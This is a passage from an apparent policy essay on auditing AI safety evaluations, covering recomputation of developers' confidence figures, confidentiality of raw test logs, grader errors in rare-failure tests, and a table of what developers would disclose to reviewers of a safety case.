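Asking for the records may be more useful than the calculation itself. A developer who expects a reviewer to ask for every run in time order has a reason to write down the stopping rule and keep records of failed attempts. Recomputation would also have required reporting the number of trials behind several of the zero-success claims that Singh examined.

The main objection is that a verified number can make weak evidence look strong. The survey bounds above are correct to the nearest percentage point but provide almost no evidence about what the model can do. An auditor might certify that a developer calculated 92.4% correctly, and an executive might read this as an endorsement of the test. Requiring recomputation could also push developers to choose large, easy tests over expert attacks, because only the tests produce tidy figures.

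This objection seems right about what a recomputed figure can show, but it is a weak reason to leave the figure unchecked. If a developer relies on a number when it decides to release a system, someone should check that number. Recomputation adds little when the developer relies on a survey or an expert's judgement. A sensible rule would therefore apply only to confidence levels and counts that the developer uses as evidence, and would require the auditor to list the uncertainties those figures leave out.

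Confidentiality is a harder problem because raw logs may contain instructions for cyberattacks or weapons, or reveal how a company trains its models. If test questions become public, later models may learn the answers in training and pass for the wrong reason. Anthropic removes text from its public reports if publishing it would increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, and shows the full version to some outside reviewers. In March, METR reviewed all five passages Anthropic had removed and found that publishing them would have harmed the company without telling the public much more about the risk.

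Auditors can do much of the calculation without the sensitive text. To count failures and find gaps, they need only a table with one row per run that lists the time, a code for the test case, the score, and the versions of the model and grader. The codes also show which runs repeat the same prompt. Before testing starts, the developer can publish a digital fingerprint of the protocol, which lets auditors detect any later change without revealing the protocol's contents.

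Such a table can't show whether the scores are right, and neither can a small sample of transcripts when failures are rare. Suppose the record of 473 trials shows one failure, but the grader missed another. With two failures, the system would not have passed. A reviewer who reads 50 transcripts chosen at random has only an 11% chance of finding the mistake, and needs to read 450 for a 95% chance. To check the scoring, someone outside the company needs access to nearly all the transcripts, under whatever security the transcripts require.

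### What a developer would have to disclose

Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues list what developers should give reviewers of a safety case. Their list includes the full design of each evaluation, the success criteria and how the developer chose them, the tools and prompts, and the exact versions of the model and its monitors. It sets representative run logs as a minimum when reviewers have no direct access to the system. Those help a reviewer understand the evidence, but recomputing a confidence figure takes every run:

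| What the developer discloses | What the reviewer does with it | Who needs to see it |
|---|---|---|
| The dated protocol, with stages, pass marks and stopping rule | Calculates the false-pass probability | Everyone, after testing if it contains sensitive details |
| One row for every run, without the text | Recounts failures and looks for gaps and repeated prompts | Everyone, if possible |
| Excluded runs, with reasons and whether the person who excluded them had seen the score | Repeats the calculation with doubtful exclusions counted as failures | Everyone, if possible |
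| Earlier and abandoned tests, and changes to the model between them | Counts the ways the system could have passed | The reviewer, with a public summary |
| How the evaluator chose the test cases, and what counts as one trial | Adjusts for similar cases and judges which uses the figure covers | Everyone |
| The grader's instructions and its results on answers that people have labelled | Adjusts for missed failures and false alarms | The reviewer |
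| Prompts, outputs, tools and monitors | Scores the runs again | The reviewer, under controlled access |
| An outside count of runs, such as a computing bill | Checks that the log is complete | The reviewer |

If a developer can't publish an item, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues want the developer to acknowledge that the item exists and explain its role in the argument. They also ask developers to specify which changes to the model or its use would invalidate the case. If the case relies on a test of rare failures, retraining the model should be one of those changes.
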